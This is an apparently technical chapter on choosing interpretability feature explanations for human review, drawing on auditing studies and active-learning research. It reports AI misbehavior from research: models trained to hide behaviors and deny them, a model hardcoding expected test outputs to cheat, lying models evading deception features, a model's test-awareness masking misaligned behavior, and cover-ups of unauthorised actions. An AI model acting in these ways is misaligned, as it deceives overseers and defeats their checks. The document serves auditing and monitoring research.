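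*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, published in 2025 by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, is a clear example of a selection funnel. Earlier work had shown that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. The OpenAI researchers ran GPT-4o on the same prompts before and after such fine-tuning, ranked the features in a dictionary by how much their activity had risen, and took the top 1,000. They then steered the model with these features to find which ones affected misaligned behavior, and ended with ten.

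The most influential feature, called "toxic persona", was active in text such as quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned model behave better. Its activity also predicted whether a model would be misaligned.

The order of the steps matters. The first two used only activity and effects, so a misleading explanation could not remove a feature from the list. People had to interpret only the features that were left. A team could review this list of ten in half an hour, while reviewing the 1,000 features that entered the steering test would have taken its whole budget.

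Shone and Dunlap made a similar comparison without a dictionary. A neuron stays in the same place during fine-tuning, so they could compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Even a small model like Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons. They applied the comparison to models with backdoors, with emergent misalignment, and with subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it. They found the neurons behind the trained behavior and built auditing methods that could find the behavior from the weights.

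The results suggest that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in the original training. Explanations of the original model's neurons may therefore still be informative after fine-tuning, and the team could concentrate its review on the neurons whose role has changed instead of starting again with the whole list. A sparse autoencoder trained only on the original model is less convenient, because its dictionary may have no entry for a direction that fine-tuning created.

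Such comparisons work unusually well on models with a narrow fine-tune. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations on the first few tokens of random, unrelated text was enough to reveal the subject of the fine-tuning. They suspect overfitting, and mixing ordinary pretraining data into the fine-tuning set largely removed the traces. A funnel that finds the planted behavior in such a test model may therefore fail on a commercial model with broader training.

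Companies have also compared features before releasing a model. For the system card published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic's researchers compared feature activity at different stages of training. Some features for fake or suspicious content had become more active on alignment tests, a sign that the model had become better at noticing tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that this mattered because the measured rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. When researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%.

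The feature comparison helped to explain the result, but the best tool for changing the behavior, according to Nanda and colleagues, was a steering vector. This simpler tool is a direction that the researchers calculated from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Features from sparse autoencoders did not do better.

### How a feature list fared in AuditBench

These examples are successes that researchers chose to publish. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *AuditBench*, which compared a list of SAE features with other ways of finding a hidden behavior. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviors, such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, or skepticism toward laws that regulate AI. They trained half on example conversations and half on documents describing the behavior, then trained all of them not to confess.

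An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the hidden behavior.

The SAE tool worked as follows:

1. The target model processed 50 general investigation prompts.
2. At every token, the software listed the 50 most active features in one layer.
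3. A language model judged whether the features at each token had a common theme, and the software discarded tokens that scored too low.
4. The agent read the remaining features and decided what to ask the target model.

The first cut still keeps many entries. If the prompts averaged 20 tokens, 50 features per token would produce 50,000 entries, though many features would appear more than once. The coherence filter then removes whole tokens whose feature lists look incoherent. Treating these lists as noise is often reasonable, but it would discard a single important feature listed with 49 unrelated ones. The filter also relies on explanations, so one vague or wrong explanation can make a meaningful list look incoherent.

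The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The SAE tool gave it little benefit on any type of model. The three most successful tools used another language model to write many varied prompts for the target, then returned all the answers. The agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs with the one that had the target continue raw text outside the chat format, and in 53.2% and 51.6% with the other two. None of the three needed access to the model's internals.

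The SAE tool did help in some cases. On one model biased against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features. The tool showed features for AI governance and for criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. A gain this large is unlikely to be chance in a single comparison, but Sheshadri and colleagues highlighted it from among many combinations of models and tools. Three other tools did better on the same model, succeeding in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

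Another case suggests that selecting features was only part of the problem, because a short list of relevant features is useful only if someone can use it to ask the right questions. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE tool found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested for this kind of cheating.

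The result shows that a team shouldn't assume a feature list is the best way to find an unknown behavior. All 56 models were narrowly fine-tuned, which may make them easier to audit than models whose bad behavior developed more gradually. That should have favored tools that look inside the model. The result doesn't measure how well people would do with the same list, or whether the explanations were right.

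### Dangerous features with harmless explanations

Filtering features by the wording of their explanations introduces errors that affect every later step. If an explanation makes an ordinary feature sound dangerous, the filter selects it and reviewers can correct the mistake. But they never see the dangerous features whose explanations sound ordinary, because the filter removes them first. Reviewers therefore find many false alarms and hardly any false reassurance, and may conclude that the explainer tends to exaggerate.

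Suppose 200 of the million features take part in deception, but only 80 of their explanations mention it. A language model selects 8,000 features whose explanations concern deception or a related topic, including all 80. Reviewing the 8,000 would take 400 hours and still miss the other 120. A random check of 300 rejected features would have less than a 4% chance of including any of those 120.

*The Secret Agenda* (2025) tested whether features whose explanations mention a behavior respond to the behavior itself. The researchers had 38 language models play a game in which lying helped them win, and some models in every family lied. In Llama and Gemma models, SAE features with automatic labels about deception were rarely active while the model lied, and steering with more than 100 of them failed to stop the lying. In another test, about insider trading, the researchers could separate deceptive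 from compliant answers by the overall pattern of feature activity, without using the labels.

There are at least two possible reasons. The labels may be wrong, because a feature can respond to text about lying without playing a part when the model itself lies. Or the dictionary may lack a feature for this kind of lie. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that SAE features can have unpredictable gaps in coverage, and reviewers can't correct an explanation for a feature that doesn't exist. The researchers call their findings preliminary, and failed steering is weak evidence because the result depends on how strongly one amplifies or suppresses each feature. Still, a team shouldn't put a feature in a deception monitor just because of its label.

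The team can run the same kind of test on its own features. It collects 200 transcripts in which the model lies and 200 on the same subjects in which it tells the truth, then counts the transcripts in each group where each feature is active. If a "deception" feature is active in 12 of the dishonest transcripts and 11 of the honest ones, it won't help a monitor, however good its detection score. If the two groups cover different subjects, the test can pick out features that respond to the subject instead of the lie.

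The test can also find features whose explanations don't mention deception, but the features it finds need a second test. If the team tests all million features and keeps those whose difference would occur by chance only once in 1,000 tries, about 1,000 irrelevant features will pass, enough to fill the entire review budget. If the team then retests every feature that passed, using new transcripts and the same threshold, about one irrelevant feature will remain.

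Two independent lists can also give a rough estimate of how much both have missed. Biologists use this method to count animals: they mark the ones they catch, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Suppose reviewers confirm 80 relevant features from the list based on wording and 50 from the list based on transcripts, and 20 are on both. The estimated total is

80 · 50 / 20 = 200

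The two lists contain 110 different features, so about 90 are still missing. The estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't make a feature more likely to be on the other. If both methods find features with a simple pattern more easily, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

For the running example, a funnel that protects against misleading explanations could look like this. The numbers are invented, except for the 100 features in the monitor.

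| Step | Features entering | Features leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Wording concerns a safety risk | 1,000,000 | 8,000 |
| Largest changes after fine-tuning | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Largest contributions to known bad behavior | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Features on at least one of these lists, apart from those in the monitor | 10,000 entries | 9,400 |
| Largest relevant effects when amplified or removed | 9,400 | 900 |
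| Together with every feature in the monitor | 900 + 100 | 1,000 |

The effect test runs after the lists are combined, so it costs about $6 instead of $680. The features in the monitor skip this test because the monitor only reads their activity, and a feature can be an excellent detector without much effect on the model's output. The team should save the features rejected at each step so that it can check a sample later and see which filter removed a feature that turned out to matter.

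### Explaining features by their effects

Some dangerous features may have poor explanations because the explainer is given the text where they are active instead of the text they cause the model to write. Paulo and colleagues define an output feature as one that causes an easily described property of the model's output. One of their examples is active where the next word is likely to concern reputation, but those passages have little else in common. An explainer given only those passages has to infer what the model was about to write, which gets harder as the model becomes more capable. If it is given text that the model writes with the feature amplified, it only has to identify reputation as the recurring topic.

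The pipeline can therefore write a second explanation for each feature, based on its effects, and give it an intervention score. For each of a set of prompts x, the model writes one text normally, g, and one while the software alters the feature, i. A scorer model then estimates how likely the explanation z is after reading each text:

S = average over prompts of [ log p(z | i) − log p(z | g) ]

Suppose the explanation is "words about reputation". The scorer gives it a log probability of −20 after reading the normal text and −12 after reading the altered text. The score is 8, so the alteration made the explanation about 3,000 times as likely. If the explanation had been "legal citations", neither text would have made it much more likely, and the score would be close to 0.

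A strong enough alteration can make any feature look easy to explain, because the model may repeat one word. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at the same strength. They measure strength by how much the alteration shifts the model's next-token probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Amplifying every feature by the same number would shift these probabilities much more for some features than for others.

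In a layer near the end of Gemma 2 9B, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. Features whose inputs were hard to describe tended to have effects that were somewhat easier to describe. The correlation is weak, so a low fuzzing score doesn't mean that a feature has a clear effect, but the correlation is a reason to keep low-scoring features on a risk list. If such a feature has a large effect on the output, the team should have the pipeline explain that effect, then give the reviewer the new explanation along with the original explanation.

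An accurate description of an effect may still not cover the case that matters. A feature could make a model flatter users in casual conversation and hide mistakes in its code during long programming tasks. If all the test prompts are casual, both the explanation and the score will miss the more serious effect. The prompts should come from the situations where the team worries about harm.

### Whether to start from a behavior instead

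Some researchers think that a team concerned about harm shouldn't begin with a dictionary. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that their group gave up trying to reverse-engineer a network almost completely. They now begin with a concrete problem, choose a task that measures progress on it, and try the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning.

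Their own work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) led them to this view. For much of 2024 they tried to make SAEs that reconstructed activations more accurately with fewer active features. They say in hindsight that this taught them little about what SAEs were good for. They learned more from testing SAEs on tasks. For example, they had expected a classifier built from a few SAE features to handle unfamiliar data better than other classifiers, but it mostly didn't. They concluded that SAEs are a powerful way to discover unexpected things, but that researchers who already know what they want to study do better to build a dataset for it.

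Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. It long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety soon, including catching misaligned behavior that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behavior. Such an investigation starts from an incident, such as a model trying to cover up an action it wasn't allowed to take.

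The argument is convincing for behaviors the team already knows about. Transcripts of a behavior lead to features that contributed to it, whereas a search of explanations leads to features whose explanations contain the right words. The toxic persona feature was found by starting with a behavior and using the dictionary to look for its cause. Reviewing a million explanations in the hope of finding the same feature would have been a poor use of time.

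Starting from behavior doesn't work when nobody has seen the behavior. A backdoor is the extreme case. In a more ordinary one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could see the behavior but would not have thought to test for its cause. During tests, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Machine-written explanations of its activations suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

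However, broad coverage doesn't guarantee discovery. For *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, researchers trained models to give a fixed reply whenever a prompt concerned a certain subject, such as fruit. They searched for directions that made the model give this reply and compared them with SAE features to work out the trigger. Their best method reliably recovered the trigger in these simple models, but none of their methods worked in more realistic ones. They also knew the reply in advance, which a real auditor may not. In AuditBench, too, automatically generated prompts covered unknown behaviors better than a list of features did.

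The case for broad coverage may get stronger as models do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who read only a model's text will then miss more, so more of the monitoring will depend on reading its internal activity. A wrong explanation used in that monitoring would also do more harm, because there would be less written reasoning to check it against.

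The objection therefore applies more to how a team searches for dangerous features than to whether it should check explanations. If people already use a feature to filter data or monitor a model, they rely on its explanation, no matter how they found the feature. The team should review those features first, then the ones it has linked to known bad behavior in tests. It should spend the rest of the risk budget on features that changed after fine-tuning or have large unexplained effects, since these are the most likely to reveal behavior it hasn't yet seen.

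## Choosing features by uncertainty

Selection by risk relies on p_i, the estimated chance that an explanation is defective, but this estimate is rough for most of the million features. Selection by uncertainty has people review the features whose verdicts are hardest to predict, in the hope that each verdict will improve the estimates for many other features. The method comes from active learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program selects the examples whose labels should improve a model the most, and people label them.

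### How active learning works

The model to improve here is a predictor of human verdicts. It can be a small classifier that takes what the team already knows about a feature, such as its scores, how often it fires and the wording of its explanation, and gives a probability for each possible verdict. The team trains it in a loop:

1. People review a small random batch of features.
2. The team trains the predictor on all the verdicts so far.
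3. The predictor estimates the verdict on every feature that nobody has reviewed.
4. A selection rule picks the next batch, for example the 100 features with the most uncertain verdicts.
5. People review that batch, and the loop returns to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Let P(y | i) be the predicted probability that feature i gets verdict y, where y is "sound", "defective" or "no clear pattern". Let y₁ be the most likely verdict and y₂ the second most likely. Three common rules pick the features with

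- the highest 1 − P(y₁ | i), called least confidence
- the lowest P(y₁ | i) − P(y₂ | i), called the margin
- the highest (1/C) · Σ_c Σ_y P_c(y | i) · ln[P_c(y | i) / P̄(y | i)], called committee disagreement

Measuring committee disagreement takes C predictors instead of one. P_c is the probability from predictor c, and P̄ is the average over the committee. The sum that measures disagreement is zero when all the predictors give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) used a committee of ten and trained each member on a different random resample of the labeled data.

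The table applies the rules to three features, using invented numbers and a committee of three predictors. All three predictors agree on each of the first two features. For the last, two predictors give a 95% chance that the explanation is sound, and the third gives 20%.

| Explanation | Sound | Defective | No clear pattern | Least confidence | Margin | Committee disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
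| "Legal citations" | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | **0.05** | 0 |
| "Technical terms" | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.27 | **0.55** | 0.17 | 0 |
| "'Stop' after a negative" | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.42 | **0.33** |

Each rule picks a different feature. If the only possible verdicts were "sound" and "defective", least confidence and margin would always pick the same feature, because both would favor the one closest to 50%. Another popular rule, entropy, measures how evenly the probability is spread over all the verdicts, and would pick "Technical terms" in this example.

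### What a verdict can teach

The explainer and the scorer are already trained and don't learn from reviews. If the team only records its 1,000 verdicts, the other 999,000 explanations and their scores stay the same. The verdicts are useful beyond the reviewed features only if the team uses them to train a predictor. Otherwise, they only help correct the explanations that people reviewed.

A predictor can apply one finding from review to many features. Suppose reviewers find that explanations are usually defective when the fuzzing score is at least 0.2 below the detection score. The predictor can then raise the estimated probability of a defect for every feature with such a gap, perhaps 30,000 in all.

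Corrections improve only the explanations that people review. In *ACT as Human*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary labeling tasks. A language model labeled all the data, a second pass estimated the chance that each label was wrong, and people corrected the labels most likely to be wrong. In an image classification task where people relabeled 11.5% of the images, a classifier trained on the resulting labels reached 88.0% accuracy, compared with 88.7% using only human labels and 81.6% using only machine labels. Part of the gain came from an adjusted training method, since ordinary training on the same labels gave 85.6%. Still, reviewing a random 11.5% of the labels would have corrected only about one error in nine.

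Lin and colleagues set the number of reviews equal to the number of labels the machine got wrong. If 20% of the million explanations are defective, this rule would require 200,000 reviews. The team's 1,000 reviews could correct at most 0.5% of the defects, so using them to correct explanations makes sense only for those that people consult often or that could do harm.

An automatic agent can apply what it learns from correcting some explanations to other features. The agent in *From Input to Output* tests its own explanations, revises them and saves the successful revisions as reusable instructions. With these instructions, the share of new features that passed all its tests rose from 58% to 92%. The agent learned from automatic feedback, but a team could add its reviewers' corrections to the saved instructions. The agent used about 758,000 tokens per feature, or roughly 26 cents at the token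 price used for detection scores. Running it on the whole dictionary would cost about $260,000, but a few thousand doubtful features would be affordable. An explanation that passes the agent's tests can still be wrong in a way that the tests don't cover.

### Signals of doubt

The pipeline already produces several signs that an explanation may be wrong. The team can use them directly to pick features for review or give them to the predictor as inputs.

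One is the probability that a language model assigns to its answer. Lin and colleagues asked a second model, the critic, whether a label was wrong, and calculated

estimated chance of an error = P("yes") / (P("yes") + P("no"))

If the critic gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 and "no" a probability of 0.20, with the rest on other words, the estimate is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.60. Some commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, but they can write an estimate as text. In the study, these estimates were usually better when the model reasoned first. Results were typically best when the critic was a different model from the one that wrote the labels.

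The other signals come from comparing two results that should agree. The table lists a likely reason for each disagreement and what would resolve it.

| Signal | Likely reason | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The critic's "yes" and "no" are about equally likely | The explanation is ambiguous | A reviewer |
| High detection score, low fuzzing score | The explanation fits the passages but points to the wrong tokens | A reviewer |
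| Two explainers write different explanations | One of them describes only part of the pattern | A reviewer |
| Two judge models give different verdicts | The explanation is vague, or the definition of a defect is | A reviewer or a clearer definition |
| The score changes from draw to draw | The test used too few passages | More passages |

Each signal can also appear when the explanation is sound. Two explainers may describe the same pattern in different words, and a fuzzing score may be low because the test marked the wrong tokens. Disagreement is also too common to be the only filter. In *From Input to Output*, two judge models agreed on 87.1% of the pass decisions about a feature's effects. At that rate, they would disagree on 129,000 of a million features. *Next Generation Active Learning* (2026) compares a small model trained for the task with the language models that label its data,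 and treats disagreement as a sign of a labeling error. The team could likewise compare its predictor with a judge model.

The last row of the table needs separate treatment. A reviewer can tell whether an explanation points to the wrong tokens. But if a score is low only because of an unlucky draw of passages, review adds little because the reviewer also sees only one draw of 20 passages.

### Averaging out the noise

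Van der Ben and colleagues measured detection scores and found an ICC between draws of 0.178 for Pythia-160M and 0.071 for Apertus-8B. With an ICC of 0.178, a feature that scores two standard deviations below the mean on one draw will score, on average, only 0.36 standard deviations below it on the next. A team that used one such draw to pick doubtful features would mostly pick features that scored low by chance.

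Averaging the scores from several draws reduces the noise. If the draws are independent, the reliability of an average of k draws is

k · ICC / (1 + (k − 1) · ICC)

To reach 0.75, the usual threshold for good reliability, the team needs 14 draws for Pythia, where the estimated ICC is 0.178, and 40 for Apertus, where it is 0.071. The 95% confidence intervals for these ICCs correspond to 10 to 21 draws for Pythia and 20 to 212 for Apertus. The formula doesn't help with simulation scores, because their ICC was close to zero and averaging has no stable differences to reveal.

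In the study, each new draw of passages also led to a new explanation, so an average over 14 draws covers 14 explanations. It measures how well the pipeline tends to explain the feature, not whether the one explanation stored in the dictionary is right. To rate the stored explanation, the team has to keep its text fixed and change only the test passages. None of the study's experiments did this, so the team would have to measure the ICC for that case itself. The study also used the same scorer throughout, so its figures don't include disagreement between judges.

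The study's ICCs can still give a rough idea of the cost. Each draw used 20 test passages, so 14 draws need 280 passages and 40 draws need 800. At the price of the detection scores, 280 passages cost 1.6 cents per feature, or $16,500 for the whole dictionary, and 800 cost 4.7 cents per feature, or $47,000. The running example already has 100 test passages per feature. If all the noise comes from the choice of test passages, these are equivalent to five draws and give a reliability of about 0.52 or 0.28, depending on the ICC.

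The team could rescore only the 50,000 features whose scores look most doubtful, which would cost $820 or $2,400 by averaging. Human review costs $3.50 per feature, so sending all 50,000 to people would cost $175,000, between 70 and 210 times as much. Many of the doubtful scores will turn out to be unremarkable. Features whose scores stay low or middling after averaging are better candidates for human review.

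Averaging removes only chance errors, so an overly broad explanation such as "the word 'stop'" can still score close to 1 on all 40 draws. A reviewer who sees near misses could find the defect in three minutes.

### When active learning beats random selection

Lowell and colleagues tested active learning on four collections of short texts, such as movie reviews, with three kinds of classifier. Each classifier picked its own training examples by entropy. With 20% of the available training texts labeled, entropy selection beat random selection in 10 of 12 cases, by at most 1.8 percentage points.

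They then trained each classifier on examples that another one had picked. This beat random selection in only 10 of 24 cases. On customer reviews, one kind of neural network reached 74.1% accuracy with random examples and 71.5% with examples that a different kind had picked. For finding names in text, however, the selected examples beat random ones by 0.3 to 1.5 points in all eight cases, including transfers. *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning* (2022) found that transfer could still fail with transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Even BERT and ELECTRA, two transformers of similar size and ability, couldn't substitute for each other when picking examples.

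Transfer matters for feature reviews because human verdicts take a lot of work to collect and will outlast the software. A team may replace its scorer within months and want to train a new predictor on the old verdicts. If the team used the old predictor to choose which features to review, those verdicts may be worse training data than verdicts on a random sample.

More recent studies have used language models as annotators. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people. The researchers trained classifiers to recognize hostility toward immigrants in German TikTok comments, starting with 30 labeled comments and adding 50 in each of ten rounds. None of four selection rules reliably beat random selection, whether people or language models supplied the labels. Entropy had the best average F1 score over the rounds in 11 of 12 comparisons,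 but its lead was small. With human labels, for example, it averaged 0.658, compared with 0.647 for random selection.

The comments had already been filtered to keep those about immigration, which may have reduced the benefit of active learning. Hakimi and colleagues cite earlier work, including a 2021 study by Karamcheti and colleagues, in which active learning often failed because of the mix of examples it had to choose from.

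Machine labels were a stronger alternative to active learning than random selection was. The 530 human labels for active learning cost $44, about 8 cents each. GPT-5.2 labeled all 25,974 comments for $28, and three of the four classifiers did better with its labels. A team could likewise have a language model judge far more explanations than people can. But the team would first have to check the model's judgments against human ones, because a model that misses the same defects as the scorer would train the predictor to miss them too.

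*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) compared three ways of choosing texts for human annotation across 37 tasks: at random, by low model confidence, and by a learned prediction of the model's errors. The differences were minor. Researchers' conclusions depended much more on how they combined the human and machine labels.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied a different use of judgments, training language models on comparisons between pairs of the models' own answers. It compared choosing the pairs by an uncertainty-based rule with choosing them at random. The rule brought no consistent gain and made each cycle about 20 times as long. It did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. In one setting, that model's scores on general tests fell by an average of 9.6 points with random pairs, because some training runs collapsed, but hardly changed with pairs chosen by the rule.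 The study tested only one selection method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

Choosing by uncertainty has also succeeded. In *Active Learning of Approximate LLM Ranking for Energy-Efficient Retrieval of Long Queries*, Porat and Yom-Tov (2026) trained a small model to predict the relevance score DeepSeek V3 would give each document in a search. In each round, DeepSeek scored the document on which the small model and a keyword search disagreed most. This beat random choice throughout. For long queries, with DeepSeek limited to 50 evaluations, 41% of the top ten results were relevant, compared with 24% for keyword search alone and 53% when DeepSeek scored every document. Mixing in some random choices lowered the 41% to 38%.

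Short queries had the opposite result. DeepSeek did worse than keyword search, with 11% relevant results against 35%, and the small model that learned from DeepSeek reached only 28%. Active learning helps a predictor reproduce the labels it is given, including the wrong ones.

The search task also had two advantages that feature reviews may lack. First, one model supplied all the labels using the same instructions, while human reviewers of explanations often disagree. Second, the two methods it compared had different strengths, as one matched keywords and the other could interpret a long description. Detection and fuzzing use similar passages and often the same scorer, so they're more likely to be wrong in the same cases.

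The team should therefore expect a small gain at best. It can check this by training one predictor on uncertain features and another on the same number of random ones, then testing both on a separate random sample. Lowell and colleagues object that such a test needs the labels that active learning is meant to make unnecessary. This is less of a problem for a team that already needs a random sample to estimate the share of defects.

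### The first verdicts

Before the first reviews, the predictor has nothing to learn from, so its probabilities can't guide the choice of features. This is called the cold start problem. Lowell and colleagues began with a random 2.5% of the available texts, or about 75 to 213 texts. Hakimi and colleagues began with 30 comments, split equally between the two classes. They could balance the classes because they already had all the labels, whereas a review team doesn't know in advance which explanations are defective.

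Porat and Yom-Tov tried six ways of choosing their first 15 documents from the list of search results. When most came from the top of the list, the early results were less stable because the small model was given few irrelevant documents. By 50 evaluations, all six did about equally well. Similarly, a first batch of only high-scoring feature explanations would contain too few defects to learn from.

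The number of random reviews needed to train a predictor depends on how common defects are. If 20% of explanations are defective, 200 random reviews will include about 40 defects, which may be enough for a simple predictor with a few inputs. If only 2% are defective, the same 200 reviews will include about four, and finding enough defects could take the whole review budget.

### Questions that nobody can answer

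Active learning usually assumes that every example has one correct label. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* that people can have good reasons to label the same example differently. If reviewers split evenly on an explanation, a good predictor will keep giving it a probability near 50%, and a selection rule such as least confidence will keep picking similar explanations.

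Suppose reviewers would split evenly on 2% of the million features, for example because they have no clear pattern. These 20,000 features would have the highest possible uncertainty, so they could fill the review budget 20 times over. Reviewing them would improve the predictor little, because the next reviewer might give the opposite verdict.

Committee disagreement offers some protection. If every predictor gives a 50% chance of a defect, the disagreement is zero and the rule does not select the feature. If half of them give 5% and the other half 95%, the disagreement is 0.49, and another verdict could show which half is right. The separate answer for "no clear pattern" also helps, because the predictor can learn to recognize such features instead of treating them as borderline defects.

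The team can look for unanswerable cases by having a second person review some of the uncertain features. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) uses a similar check, giving the model's instructions to two people who did not help set the correct answers. If they make the same mistakes as the model, the task is probably ambiguous. If two reviewers disagree on most of the uncertain features in a batch, the team should clarify its definition of a defect or exclude such features before paying for the next batch.

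A machine's answer can be right even when its confidence is low. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes a project on clinical trial documents in which people checked the 40 decisions where a language model had the least confidence, and confirmed 35. They also checked 24 random decisions and confirmed them all. Low confidence may have pointed to some of the five errors, but if those errors had been scattered at random over the 64 decisions, all five would have landed among the 40 about 9% of the time.

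### Confidently wrong explanations

Selection by uncertainty can't find a defect if every signal indicates that the explanation is sound. For example, the explanation "the word 'stop'" can score high on both detection and fuzzing, two explainers can both write it, and repeated draws can all agree. The predictor then gives a low chance of a defect, and the feature never comes up for review.

The table uses invented numbers to show the effect on the whole dictionary. The predictor has learned that high scores go with sound explanations, but it is overconfident. The team spends all 1,000 reviews on the most uncertain features, and the last column shows what reviewing 1,000 random features would find on average.

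| Scores | Features | Predicted chance of a defect | Actual defects | Reviews by uncertainty | Defects found | Defects found at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700,000 | 2% | 70,000 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Middling | 200,000 | 45% | 70,000 | 1,000 | 350 | 70 |
| Low | 100,000 | 97% | 60,000 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| **All** | 1,000,000 | | 200,000 | 1,000 | **350** | **200** |

Selection by uncertainty finds more defects in total, but it finds none of the 70,000 defects among the high-scoring explanations, which people are most likely to trust. It also skips 40,000 sound explanations with low scores, which the team might discard. Further rounds won't help much, because they add verdicts on features with middling scores and leave the 2% estimate untested.

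The problem may be worse if the predictor learns from a language model's verdicts. Hakimi and colleagues found that their classifiers made between 2% and 14% of their errors with confidence above 0.90 when they used human labels, and between 11% and 39% when they used machine labels. They warn that with machine labels, a system that sends only low-confidence cases to people would catch fewer of its errors.

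Adding near misses to the automatic test would lower the scores of some of these explanations, so they could then come up for review. The team can also review 100 randomly chosen high-scoring features. If the 2% estimate were right, the team would find about two defects. In the example it would find about ten, enough to show that the predictor is overconfident but too few to estimate the error precisely.

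### What the verdicts can't be used for

A team that reviewed only the uncertain features in the table would find defects in 350 of 1,000 explanations. If it reported 35% as the overall defect rate, it would overstate the true rate of 20%. Weighting the verdicts afterward can't correct this, because a rule that always takes the most uncertain features gives all the others an inclusion probability of zero, so no verdict can represent them.

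Mixing such verdicts with machine judgments doesn't solve the problem either. *Large Language Model Hacking* tested replacing some of a model's labels with human ones and analyzing the combined set without correction. In 30 to 38% of cases, the analysis showed a difference between groups where none existed, although the statistical tests should have limited such errors to 5%. One method that corrected for the model's errors brought the rate down to 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But such corrections require every item to have a known, nonzero chance of being selected for human labeling.

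The team can meet that condition by making uncertainty raise a feature's chance of selection without fully determining it. For example, the learned rule in *Large Language Model Hacking* draws texts in proportion to the predicted chance of an error and mixes in 10% uniform random sampling. Most reviews still go to doubtful cases, but any text can be selected, including those the model appears to get right.

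## The three strategies compared in document review, tax audits and inspections

No published study seems to have compared the three strategies by giving people the same number of features to review under each. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compared explanations of influential features with explanations of random ones, but it used language models to test them and did not compare ways of allocating reviews.

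In *TRACE* (2026), people labeled records of AI agents at work to show what caused a failure. A classifier needed 300 labeled records to reach an F1 score of 0.65 when the records were chosen by uncertainty, and 400 when they were chosen at random. The difference disappeared with more labels.

Better evidence comes from lawyers, safety inspectors, pollution regulators and tax authorities, who have long had more cases than they can check. This evidence is indirect, because each field measures success differently and has its own reasons why one strategy did best.

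### Legal document review

In a lawsuit, one side may have to search hundreds of thousands of its own documents for those the other side has requested. In technology-assisted review, a classifier learns from the lawyers' decisions about which documents are relevant and helps choose what they read next. *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2014) compared three ways of choosing documents for the lawyers to read. It tested them on eight review tasks, with collections of about 290,000 to 1.1 million documents, and used decisions from earlier reviews to simulate a reviewer who reads 1,000 documents at a time.

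- Likeliest first: the reviewer starts with 1,000 documents from a keyword search, then always reads the 1,000 that the classifier rates most likely to be relevant.
- Uncertainty: the reviewer starts with the same 1,000, then reads those about which the classifier is least certain. When training ends, the reviewer reads the remaining documents in order of likely relevance.
- Random training: the reviewer trains the classifier on random documents, then reads the rest in order of likely relevance.

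The table shows how many documents the reviewer had to read, including those for training, to find 75% of the relevant ones. For uncertainty and random training, it assumes that training ended at the best possible moment, which a real team could only know in hindsight.

| Task | Share of relevant documents | Likeliest first | Uncertainty | Random training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 203 | 0.25% | 6,000 | 6,000 | 99,000 |
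| 201 | 0.34% | 6,000 | 7,000 | 56,000 |
| A | 0.36% | 11,000 | 12,000 | 85,000 |
| C | 0.48% | 4,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| 207 | 1.22% | 11,000 | 13,000 | 35,000 |
| 202 | 1.31% | 11,000 | 12,000 | 26,000 |
| B | 1.52% | 8,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| D | 3.92% | 18,000 | 18,000 | 37,000 |
| **All eight** | | **75,000** | **83,000** | **365,000** |

Random training required almost five times as much reading as likeliest first, but it still used a classifier to choose most of the documents. A reviewer who read in random order throughout would have to read about 75% of the collection, or 543,000 documents for task 201.

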